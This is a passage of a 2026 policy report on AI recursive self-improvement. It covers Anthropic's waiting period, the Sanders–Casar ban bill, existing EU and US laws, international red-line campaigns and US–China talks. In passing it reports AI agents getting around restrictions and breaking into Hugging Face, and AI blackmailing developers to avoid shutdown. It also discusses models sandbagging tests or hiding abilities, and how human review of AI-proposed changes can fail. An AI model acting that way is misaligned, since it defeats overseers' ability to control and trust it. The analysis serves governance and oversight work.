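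The 14-day trial is only slight evidence of Anthropic's sincerity. In June the AI researcher Gary Marcus dismissed the company's call for a joint slowdown as "cost-free" rhetoric about an option it did not plan to take. The trial does slow Anthropic down, but not by much. If a new model makes its research 20% faster than the previous one did, waiting 14 days sets the company back by a little over two days. The trial is more useful as a rehearsal. Before a law makes the wait four to six times as long, Anthropic can learn how to separate safety work from other research and which records evaluators need.

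### Rivals who do not wait

A US law would bind American companies equally, which would remove part of the reason they race. There is no such law yet, and Anthropic is the only company waiting. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and its product lead Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

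The law would not apply to foreign rivals. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each wait delayed a company by its full length, 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead after two model generations, and 60-day waits would use up a 12-month lead after six. The actual delays would be shorter because companies could keep using older models, but they would grow as AI became more useful for research. A government would be most afraid of falling behind at that point.

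Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips to protect America's lead while its companies slow down. The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down while pulling further ahead. It cites the race model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a trailing rival stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. Export controls could still gain time by slowing the rival, but they would not give it a reason to adopt a waiting period of its own.

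### Howard's alternative

Jeremy Howard's idea also restricts how a developer uses its own model: the company with the best model should not use it for frontier research, but everyone else may. Its purpose is to narrow the gap between companies. Howard's restriction would apply only to the leader, for as long as it led, whereas Amodei's wait applies to every frontier developer and ends after a fixed time.

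The waiting period might not slow recursive self-improvement at all. Suppose company A has the best model and may not use it for research, but company B may. B uses A's model to build a better one and takes the lead. Now B may not use its new model for research, but A can use it to overtake B in turn. The best model in the world is still used to build each new one, but by a competitor of the company that made it.

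The leader would also have a strong incentive to avoid the restriction. It could keep its best model secret so that another company appeared to lead, or hold its published scores just below a rival's. If the restriction were voluntary, the leader would have to give up its advantage and give competitors the means to overtake it, with nothing from them in return. A waiting period would burden any one company less, because all of them would bear it and each could use its new model to help build the next once the wait ended.

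## The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence and the laws already in force

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also outlaw models that can automate AI research, even if a company uses them only internally. Congress has not passed it. Laws already in force in the European Union and California mostly require frontier developers to assess risks and report them.

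### From an open letter to a bill

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute also asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. Companies did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. In October 2025 the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports going ahead.

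The Statement has no rule for deciding when scientists agree or for measuring public support. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, whereas Amodei puts it on those who want to stop. According to Common Dreams, he wrote in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That requires only one company's belief, a much easier condition to meet than scientific consensus.

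*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that Sanders cited both documents in support of an earlier bill. That bill, which he introduced on 25 March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. On 3 September he announced the superintelligence bill, making him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar introduced it on 23 September.

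The new bill is stricter than the Statement in that its ban on superintelligence is permanent. Even if scientists came to agree that superintelligence was safe, Congress would have to repeal or amend the law to lift the ban. The accompanying pause on advanced AI, however, would end once a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place.

### What the bill would ban

Sanders and Casar have described superintelligence in two ways. Their one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Under both descriptions, a system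 also counts if it could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The later wording sets a higher bar for performance, since current models arguably already match people at a broad range of tasks.

The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece that quotes the bill. The bill deals with recursive self-improvement mainly through a clause on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even internally, a system that displays any of them.

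The first trait on the list is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include a system's ability to hack into computers, deceive people, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Reason and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

When Casar presented the bill, he described its aim more narrowly, saying it targeted models that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The clause covers more than this full recursive self-improvement. A model can greatly accelerate research while people direct all of it, so the clause also covers AI-assisted AI research, which Ball wants to protect. The clause restricts a model's capabilities regardless of how its developer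 uses it, so a company that supplied a model only to hospitals would break the law if the model could automate AI research. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, would restrict only the use of a new model.

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use, citing the sponsors' statement that models "can automate research to build smarter AI". A company could reply that today's models automate only part of the research. American courts generally resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so the company's argument might succeed. Judges would still have to decide what "greatly accelerate" means. METR's figures imply that AI speeds up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.67, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is enough.

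The other traits are less open to interpretation. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions and broke into Hugging Face in July, so the hacking clause would probably cover some current frontier models even if courts read the research clause narrowly. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. It would probably spare simpler ones, but that is little reassurance to frontier companies.

### Enforcement, penalties and prospects

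A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the bans, with advice from a board of scientists. Developers would submit plans to it before building an advanced system and would need its approval before releasing one to the public. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their existence. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities from other systems. Removing a capability could prove difficult, because a model trained to refuse a task may retain the underlying ability in its weights, and further training can bring it back.

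Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

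Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. Developers cannot reliably predict which abilities a model will gain in training, so a researcher who started a large run knowing that a banned trait might emerge could be prosecuted even if they did not want it to. This would make the law a strong deterrent, but it could also deter safe projects, because a careful researcher would be most likely to have written down the risk.

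Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate, was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before it was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". If he vetoed the bill, overriding him would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

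On 6 November, the day after METR published its findings on Anthropic, Casar wrote "Ban RSI" on X. In an interview released five days later, he proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement and that he thought might win some Republican votes. Such a bill could leave out the new department and the definition of superintelligence, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the current bill does not.

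### How to ban something that does not exist yet

A law against superintelligence has to restrict something that officials can observe before superintelligence exists, because once it exists, its developer might be unable to control it. Nuclear law can restrict enriched uranium, a physical material that a bomb needs and that inspectors can measure. AI has no close equivalent. The main candidates for restriction are the computing power used to train a model, its scores on tests, and how independently it does research.

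| What the law measures | When officials could know it | How a dangerous system might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training starts | Better algorithms reach the same ability with less |
| Test scores | Once at least an unfinished model exists | The tests miss an ability, or the model hides it |
| Autonomy in research | While the model is working | People approve its decisions without understanding them |

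Computing power is the easiest to check. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill would set up a federal testing programme and fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Sanders's data centre bill would limit computing power more crudely, by stopping new construction. Officials could easily spot a new data centre, but companies could keep using existing ones.

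A fixed threshold for computing power also becomes less useful over time. If software advances double training efficiency every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues estimate, efficiency doubles eight times in three years. A model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would then take 256 times fewer, or about 4 × 10^23. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold to match, but it would gradually cover many smaller developers. The threshold also leaves out the computing power a company uses to run its models after training. Thousands of copies of a model below the threshold could do a great deal of research.

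Tests come closer to measuring the danger itself. But a test of whether AI exceeds human performance "across most domains" needs a list of domains and a decision about which humans to compare it with. Suppose officials test a model in 100 domains, and it beats the average adult in 80 of them but the best specialists in only 30. The model would count as superintelligent when compared with average adults but not with specialists. A developer could also evade the ban by training its model to do badly on the official tests. Officials could ask outside experts to draw out the model's full abilities, as some evaluators already do, though failing to find an ability would not prove that the model lacks it.

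Autonomy bears most directly on recursive self-improvement, and officials could learn from a company's computer logs which experiments an AI system chose, ran and approved. It is harder to decide how much human involvement is enough. If the law required a person to approve each experiment, a company could assign one employee to approve thousands a day. A stricter rule could require reviewers to explain in writing why they accepted a change to the next model, and officials could question them about a random sample of these decisions. The extra work would slow research, which is one of the rule's purposes.

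Lists of banned traits can also encourage companies to redesign products around them. The 1994 federal assault weapons ban covered some rifles by name and others by combinations of features, and manufacturers then sold similar rifles without the listed features. An AI company could similarly try to divide research among several models, none of which could automate it alone. A law could prevent this by treating models that work together as a single system.

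These measures work better together. Officials could use computing power to decide which companies to inspect, tests to find models that can do substantial AI research, and logs to check how staff use those models. The computing threshold could then be fairly low, because crossing it would lead only to an inspection.

### What the existing laws require

None of the main laws directly limits how far a company may use one model to build the next. Several require developers to assess the risks of internal use, and the European Union can order changes to a model in some circumstances.

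| Law | When it applies | Maximum penalty | Power to stop internal AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |

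California's law explicitly covers internal use. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

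SB 53 also makes a company's promises partly enforceable, because the state attorney general can seek a penalty if the company does not follow its published framework. If Anthropic put its 14-day wait into that framework, breaking the rule could become a legal violation. But a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would have let Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause.

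New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature originally passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, so the law requires developers to plan and report but can't keep a dangerous model off the market. Illinois's SB 315 puts more emphasis on outside audits. An audit is a better check on whether a developer followed its safety plan than the developer's own word, but it does not by itself stop the work.

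The EU AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand measures to reduce a serious risk and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

It is less clear whether these powers apply to a model that a company never sells. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes models used purely for internal processes, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Even if the Commission could act, its strongest power would be to restrict access to the European market. A company could keep its best research model in the United States and sell Europeans a different one.

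The Act's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, addresses automated research more directly. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when assessing systemic risks. A company that signs the code promises to continue developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is the closest that any of these rules comes to a duty to stop, but signing is voluntary, and the company decides both what level of risk is acceptable and whether its model meets that standard.

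The penalties also differ greatly in size. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $122 million a day in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, the maximum California penalty for one violation equals about 12 minutes of revenue, while a European fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be about $1.3 billion. A fine that large could affect whether a company decides to comply, while the American fines probably matter more for the bad publicity they would bring.

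The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Nobody can enforce it in court. If the outside auditors are free to publish what they find, they could still make it harder for a company to hide what it does with its models.

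### Objections to a ban and its supporters' answers

Critics such as Amodei and Ball think a ban would sacrifice too many of AI's benefits. Casar says he is also excited about medical breakthroughs but expects less dangerous systems to deliver them. Whether he is right depends on how narrowly lawmakers draw the list of banned traits, because some models with dangerous capabilities also have beneficial uses. Restricting access to such models, or particular uses of them, would preserve more of these benefits than banning possession.

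Delaying the benefits of superintelligence is also better than losing them permanently, which favours the Statement's conditional ban over the bill's permanent one. Some supporters think the danger justifies even a permanent loss. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly and supported the bill because "we shouldn't be playing such games".

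The sponsors also argue that companies have failed to regulate themselves. Casar says no other industry works through voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. Sanders's office claimed that none of the leading developers had taken meaningful steps to honour their statements about pausing. This was an exaggeration, since OpenAI paused in August. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and restart, which supports the case for an outside authority, though not necessarily for a permanent ban. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their bill because he wanted "a more measured approach".

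Vagueness is easier to fix than the other problems. Congress could remove the words "could lead to", publish a closed list of tests and let companies ask the department in advance whether a planned model would be legal. Each change would also make the law easier to evade. Because the penalties go up to 20 years in prison, there is a good case for accepting some evasion so that people can know what is illegal. A law that relied on fines and orders to stop a particular project could use broader definitions, because a mistake would do less harm.

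The hardest objection to answer is that development would continue abroad. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls on the technology that foreign developers need. Those controls could slow foreign rivals for a time. But if Chinese companies are six to 12 months behind, as Amodei estimates, they would probably catch up within a year or two of a permanent ban, even if the controls worked fairly well.

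If superintelligence would be disastrous whoever built it, an American ban would at least remove several of the developers most likely to build it soon and give others more time. If the outcome depends mainly on how careful the developer is, the ban could give the lead to a less careful one. Congress could avoid that risk by having the ban take effect only when other leading countries adopted one, but American companies could keep working toward superintelligence until then.

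## The call for an international red line by the end of 2026

An American ban would leave developers in other countries free to continue, so some scientists and campaigners want governments to agree on the same limit everywhere. Chinese and Western researchers proposed a red line on self-improvement in March 2024. A campaign launched in September 2025 gave governments until the end of 2026 to adopt red lines for AI. By early December 2026, governments had issued several joint statements but agreed on no binding limit.

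### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of leading AI researchers and policy experts, mainly from China and Western countries. The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its 24 signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, according to *AI Safety in China #13*. Most of the others worked in China, the United States or Britain.

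They proposed that no AI "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". They applied this to exact copies and to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The second phrase covers the process that worries people most, in which a model builds a separate successor without changing itself. Their other red lines concerned seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks, and misleading developers or regulators about any of these dangers.

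The signatories also outlined how to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met common standards. This condition would pressure governments that wanted to stay out, but, like the European Union's market powers, it would have less effect on models that companies use only internally.

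The scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The officials' response did not commit them to anything, but the scientists had more contact with China than the biologists had at Asilomar. The dialogues have since turned to other dangers as well. At the 2026 meeting in London, participants concentrated on cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, and treated loss of control over AI as one of the broader challenges ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

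### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

More than 200 public figures, including 10 Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. They urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" with robust enforcement. According to CoinGeek, they chose that date because they thought waiting longer could leave less room, technically and politically, to intervene effectively.

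The appeal leaves governments to choose the red lines, but the campaign suggested examples. Some concern how people use AI, such as giving it authority over nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern how AI systems behave. According to Blog Watch's *AI red lines*, these include rules that no AI should copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, and that people must be able to shut a system down immediately if they lose control of it.

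Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie heads CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that helped organise the appeal. He wants the limits to apply before any harm occurs. According to Fast Company South Africa (2025), developers would have to prove in advance, through technical tests and independent verification, that their systems would not cross the lines. Liability alone would come too late if the first serious violation were irreversible.

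The campaign's example is looser than the Beijing version in two ways. It covers only "significant" improvement, which exempts routine changes but requires someone to decide what is significant. It also omits the Beijing version's requirement that people assist in the work, and requires only their permission.

### What counts as human approval

Neither version specifies what a person has to approve. If one approval can cover a whole project, a chief executive could approve building the next model and leave everything else to AI systems, which would be full recursive self-improvement with explicit human authorisation. The Beijing requirement for human assistance would rule this out, but a company might satisfy it by having an employee do some trivial part of the work.

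Requiring approval for each change can become meaningless when there are too many changes to review properly. If AI systems propose 200 changes to a training process each day and one person reviews them all in an eight-hour shift, that person has 2.4 minutes for each change. That may be enough to read a short summary, but not to check the code, repeat an experiment or work out how the change might interact with the other 199.

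If AI systems propose ten times as many changes, the reviewer has about 14 seconds for each. A company could hire more reviewers, but the number it needs depends on how carefully they work.

| Time spent on each change | Changes one person can review in a day | Reviewers needed for 200 changes a day | Reviewers needed for 2,000 changes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 200 | 1 | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 13 | 125 |
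| 2 hours | 4 | 50 | 500 |

A company with one reviewer could instead check a random sample. If the reviewer spends half an hour on each of 16 changes, a single harmful change among the 200 has an 8% chance of being in the sample. If ten of the 200 are harmful, the chance of examining at least one is about 57%. Sampling can therefore reveal a widespread problem but will usually miss a rare one, and one harmful change may be enough to corrupt a successor.

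Reviewers also need an independent way to judge what they are approving. If the AI system that proposes a change also summarizes it, a reviewer who relies on that summary is trusting the system they are supposed to check. The Beijing red line on deception addresses this danger, but nobody can yet reliably show that a model is being honest about its work.

These gaps matter more under competition. If one company employs 125 careful reviewers and a rival has ten people click through the same number of changes, both would meet a requirement for approval, but the rival would move faster and spend less. The careful company would then have a reason to lower its standards to its rival's level.

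Reviewers would need to be free to reject a change without penalty. Inspectors could ask them to explain their decisions and test them by secretly inserting harmless copies of known faults into the changes they review. If reviewers caught only five of 20, their approval would not amount to control. Catching all 20 would be less conclusive, since a capable model might make subtler mistakes or hide them.

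Approval can be more meaningful for a few large decisions, such as whether to start a training run or let a new model do research. Staff could spend weeks on each decision, and a regulator could easily check whether they had. But approving a run gives staff little control over what AI systems change later, so a rule would need to cover both the large decisions and a manageable number of the small ones.

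Another difficulty is that the words "should be able to" make the Beijing red line, like the Sanders–Casar bill, a limit on what a system can do, not just on what its developer lets it do. Officials would therefore have to test for hidden abilities. The World Economic Forum (2025) instead describes red lines as limits on behaviour, such as unauthorised self-replication or breaking into computer systems. Investigators can more easily establish whether a system did something than whether it could have, but they may find out only afterwards.

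### What the United Nations asked for

As the deadline approached, the strongest demands came from Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, who called for international red lines and independent verification in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. He said AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off is "too powerful", according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). The European Union already bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but Türk was describing a limit on the capabilities of AI systems.

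A week later he sent an open letter to governments and AI developers. He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and asked the countries that host frontier companies to require incident reports, verify what models can do, and make companies examine their effects on human rights. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he also wanted China and the United States to align their rules so that competition would not weaken them.

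In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), policy director at the Future of Life Institute, reports that Türk's letter also urged countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe. This demand goes further than requiring human approval, because companies would have to restrict the process even if people supervised every step. But Türk has no power to bind states or companies, and someone would still have to decide when the research was sufficient.

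### The leaders' statement

On 21 September, 22 political leaders published a statement initiated by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission. In President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
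- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders wrote that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control", but did not mention recursive self-improvement. Their first request concerns testing before release, so it could miss a model that a company uses only internally to build the next one. Their third request would have states meet after a model crossed a threshold, but would not require anyone to stop. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that the leaders did not set the thresholds or call outright for a slowdown.

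The Jakarta Post reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the statement's first signatories. The United States and China have the most direct authority over nearly all the leading developers. The signatories have some influence as customers and by controlling access to their markets, especially the European one, but they cannot inspect a data centre in California or Shanghai without permission.

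Campaigners tried to make the leaders' request more specific. On 24 September, three non-profits (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect) wrote in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) that more than 27 heads of state and government had signed the leaders' statement. The non-profits asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it could be done safely, and to turn the companies' own thresholds into a common one that outsiders would verify. An independent authority would have enforcement powers that also covered internal deployment, and auditors would decide what to test and be free to publish their findings.

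Governments would save time by starting from the companies' thresholds, but they would still have to choose between, for example, Anthropic's doubling of the rate of progress and OpenAI's fivefold acceleration. They would also have to agree on how to measure the rate, which METR and Anthropic found difficult even with Anthropic's internal data.

### The Paris Call and Burnham's warning

France took a separate initiative in November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirmed a common responsibility to build advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). CeSIA objected that the call had no means of enforcement. A shutdown mechanism is useful when people notice that a system is out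 of control, but it does not limit how much of the next model may be built by a system that appears to be under control.

On 30 November, the day Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published their own proposals, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a tipping point. He relied on a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

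Burnham wanted countries to agree that people must always retain control over AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office at 10 Downing Street listed four aims for an agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. It described people as having control when AI does what they want and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in. This is a more useful test than whether a person approved each change, because someone who approves 200 changes a day without understanding them would fail it.

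Burnham hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, when Britain hosts the G20 summit of major economies. That would be almost a year after the campaign's deadline, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act. The G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike the group behind the September statement. But Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that Trump dismissed international guardrails in September.

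### What governments had agreed by early December

Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk about AI, but no international agreement gave the campaign's demands legal force.

| What the Global Call asked for | The position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An international agreement | Joint statements that bound nobody |
| Clear red lines | General support for human control, but no common threshold for self-improvement |
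| Verification | A request to explore an institution that could enable it |
| Robust enforcement | No international body with the power to stop a developer |

Governments could still have signed a declaration before the end of the month, but a working system of inspection and enforcement was no longer realistic by then. Negotiations to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention failed after six years, even though its members had already agreed on what to ban.

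### False comfort or a first step

A vague red line can do harm if politicians sign it and then treat the problem as solved. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, warned that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years, during which companies could continue undisturbed. He prefers enforcing existing European law and anti-hacking laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Such penalties might well prevent another intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. They would do less about recursive self-improvement, because a company can automate its research without hacking anyone.

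Supporters of red lines can reply that countries usually agree on a norm before they accept inspections and penalties. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons in 1925, and the ban on possessing them followed in 1972. Officials can also cite a shared norm when they propose a law, and the norm makes it harder for a company to defend openly crossing the line. But the second ban took 47 years and still has no inspectors, and many people calling for a limit on AI expect to need one within a few years.

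The Berg letter had no legal force but worked much faster, and biologists could easily tell which experiments it covered. A similar appeal on AI could ask companies not to let AI systems choose and carry out changes to a frontier model unless a person had examined each change for a stated minimum time. Companies would dispute the details, but they would know what they had agreed to.

Precision also matters if the race is an assurance game, because each side must be able to tell whether the others are complying. A company whose model built its successor with no human involvement would cross almost any version of the line. Most disputes would concern companies whose staff still approved the work but understood less and less of it. Under a vague rule, each company could believe that it was complying and its rivals were cheating, and so have the same reason to race as before.

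## The United States and China: restraint between rivals

A country that slows its AI companies may let a rival take the lead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Amodei said the "toughest dilemma" for his own plan was the possibility that China would not slow down. Recursive self-improvement strengthens the objection to slowing down, because a small lead could grow by itself and a country that fell behind might never catch up.

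### How much time the lead would buy

How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends on how far behind China is, and the published estimates measure different things. In January 2026 Epoch AI compared the best models from each country on its capabilities index and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that openly available models were four to eight months behind closed ones, and in May 2026 Edwards and Emberson put that gap at four months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so these two figures are a rough guide to the gap between the countries. Amodei's estimate that American companies lead by six to 12 months is his own judgement.

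Qi cites a smaller-sounding figure from Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. A small difference in scores can also hide a large difference in ability when models already get nearly everything right. Published comparisons mostly cover released models, so they miss those that companies in either country keep for internal use.

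If a leader that is six months ahead stops completely while its rival keeps advancing at the leader's former pace, the rival catches up in six months. If the leader halves its speed instead, the rival needs 12 months, but in that time the leader does six months' worth of its usual development. Either way, the leader gains six extra months for safety work. The extra time is therefore about as long as the lead, however the leader spreads it out. If a shortage of chips halves the rival's pace, a complete stop can last twice as long.

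| Estimate | Lead | Extra time if the rival keeps its pace | Extra time if the rival's pace halves and the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, open and closed models | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| AI Security Institute, open and closed models | 4 to 8 months | 4 to 8 months | 8 to 16 months |
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models | 7 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| Amodei, Chinese and American companies | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 24 months |

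OpenAI's pauses, which totalled 25 days, and Anthropic's six-week delay are much shorter than every estimate of the US lead over China. Amodei hopes for one or two extra years of alignment work, but his own highest estimate of the lead is one year, so even one extra year would use up the whole lead. Two years would require China to slow down as well, by choice or for lack of chips.

The rival's pace may also depend on the leader's. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese progress relies heavily on this, a leader that stopped releasing better models would leave its rivals less to copy, and they would take longer to catch up than the table suggests.

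### What the two governments have agreed

Trump's main aim is to keep America's lead in AI. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in September, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI. He also said that its "bad elements" needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

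The Trump administration is nevertheless talking to China about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first discussion in September. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days later, they agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both leaders accepted that term. China's commerce ministry described the first session as a dialogue on artificial intelligence held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The link to trade probably matters more than the difference in name, because the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and a new tariff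 dispute could easily interrupt the AI talks.

InfoCom noted that the White House announced the incident channel without a starting date, a list of incidents that would call for a warning, or rules on what each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology consultant Paul Triolo suggested one possible trigger, an AI agent that broke into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. Neither trigger would cover a company whose model built its successor without causing visible harm.

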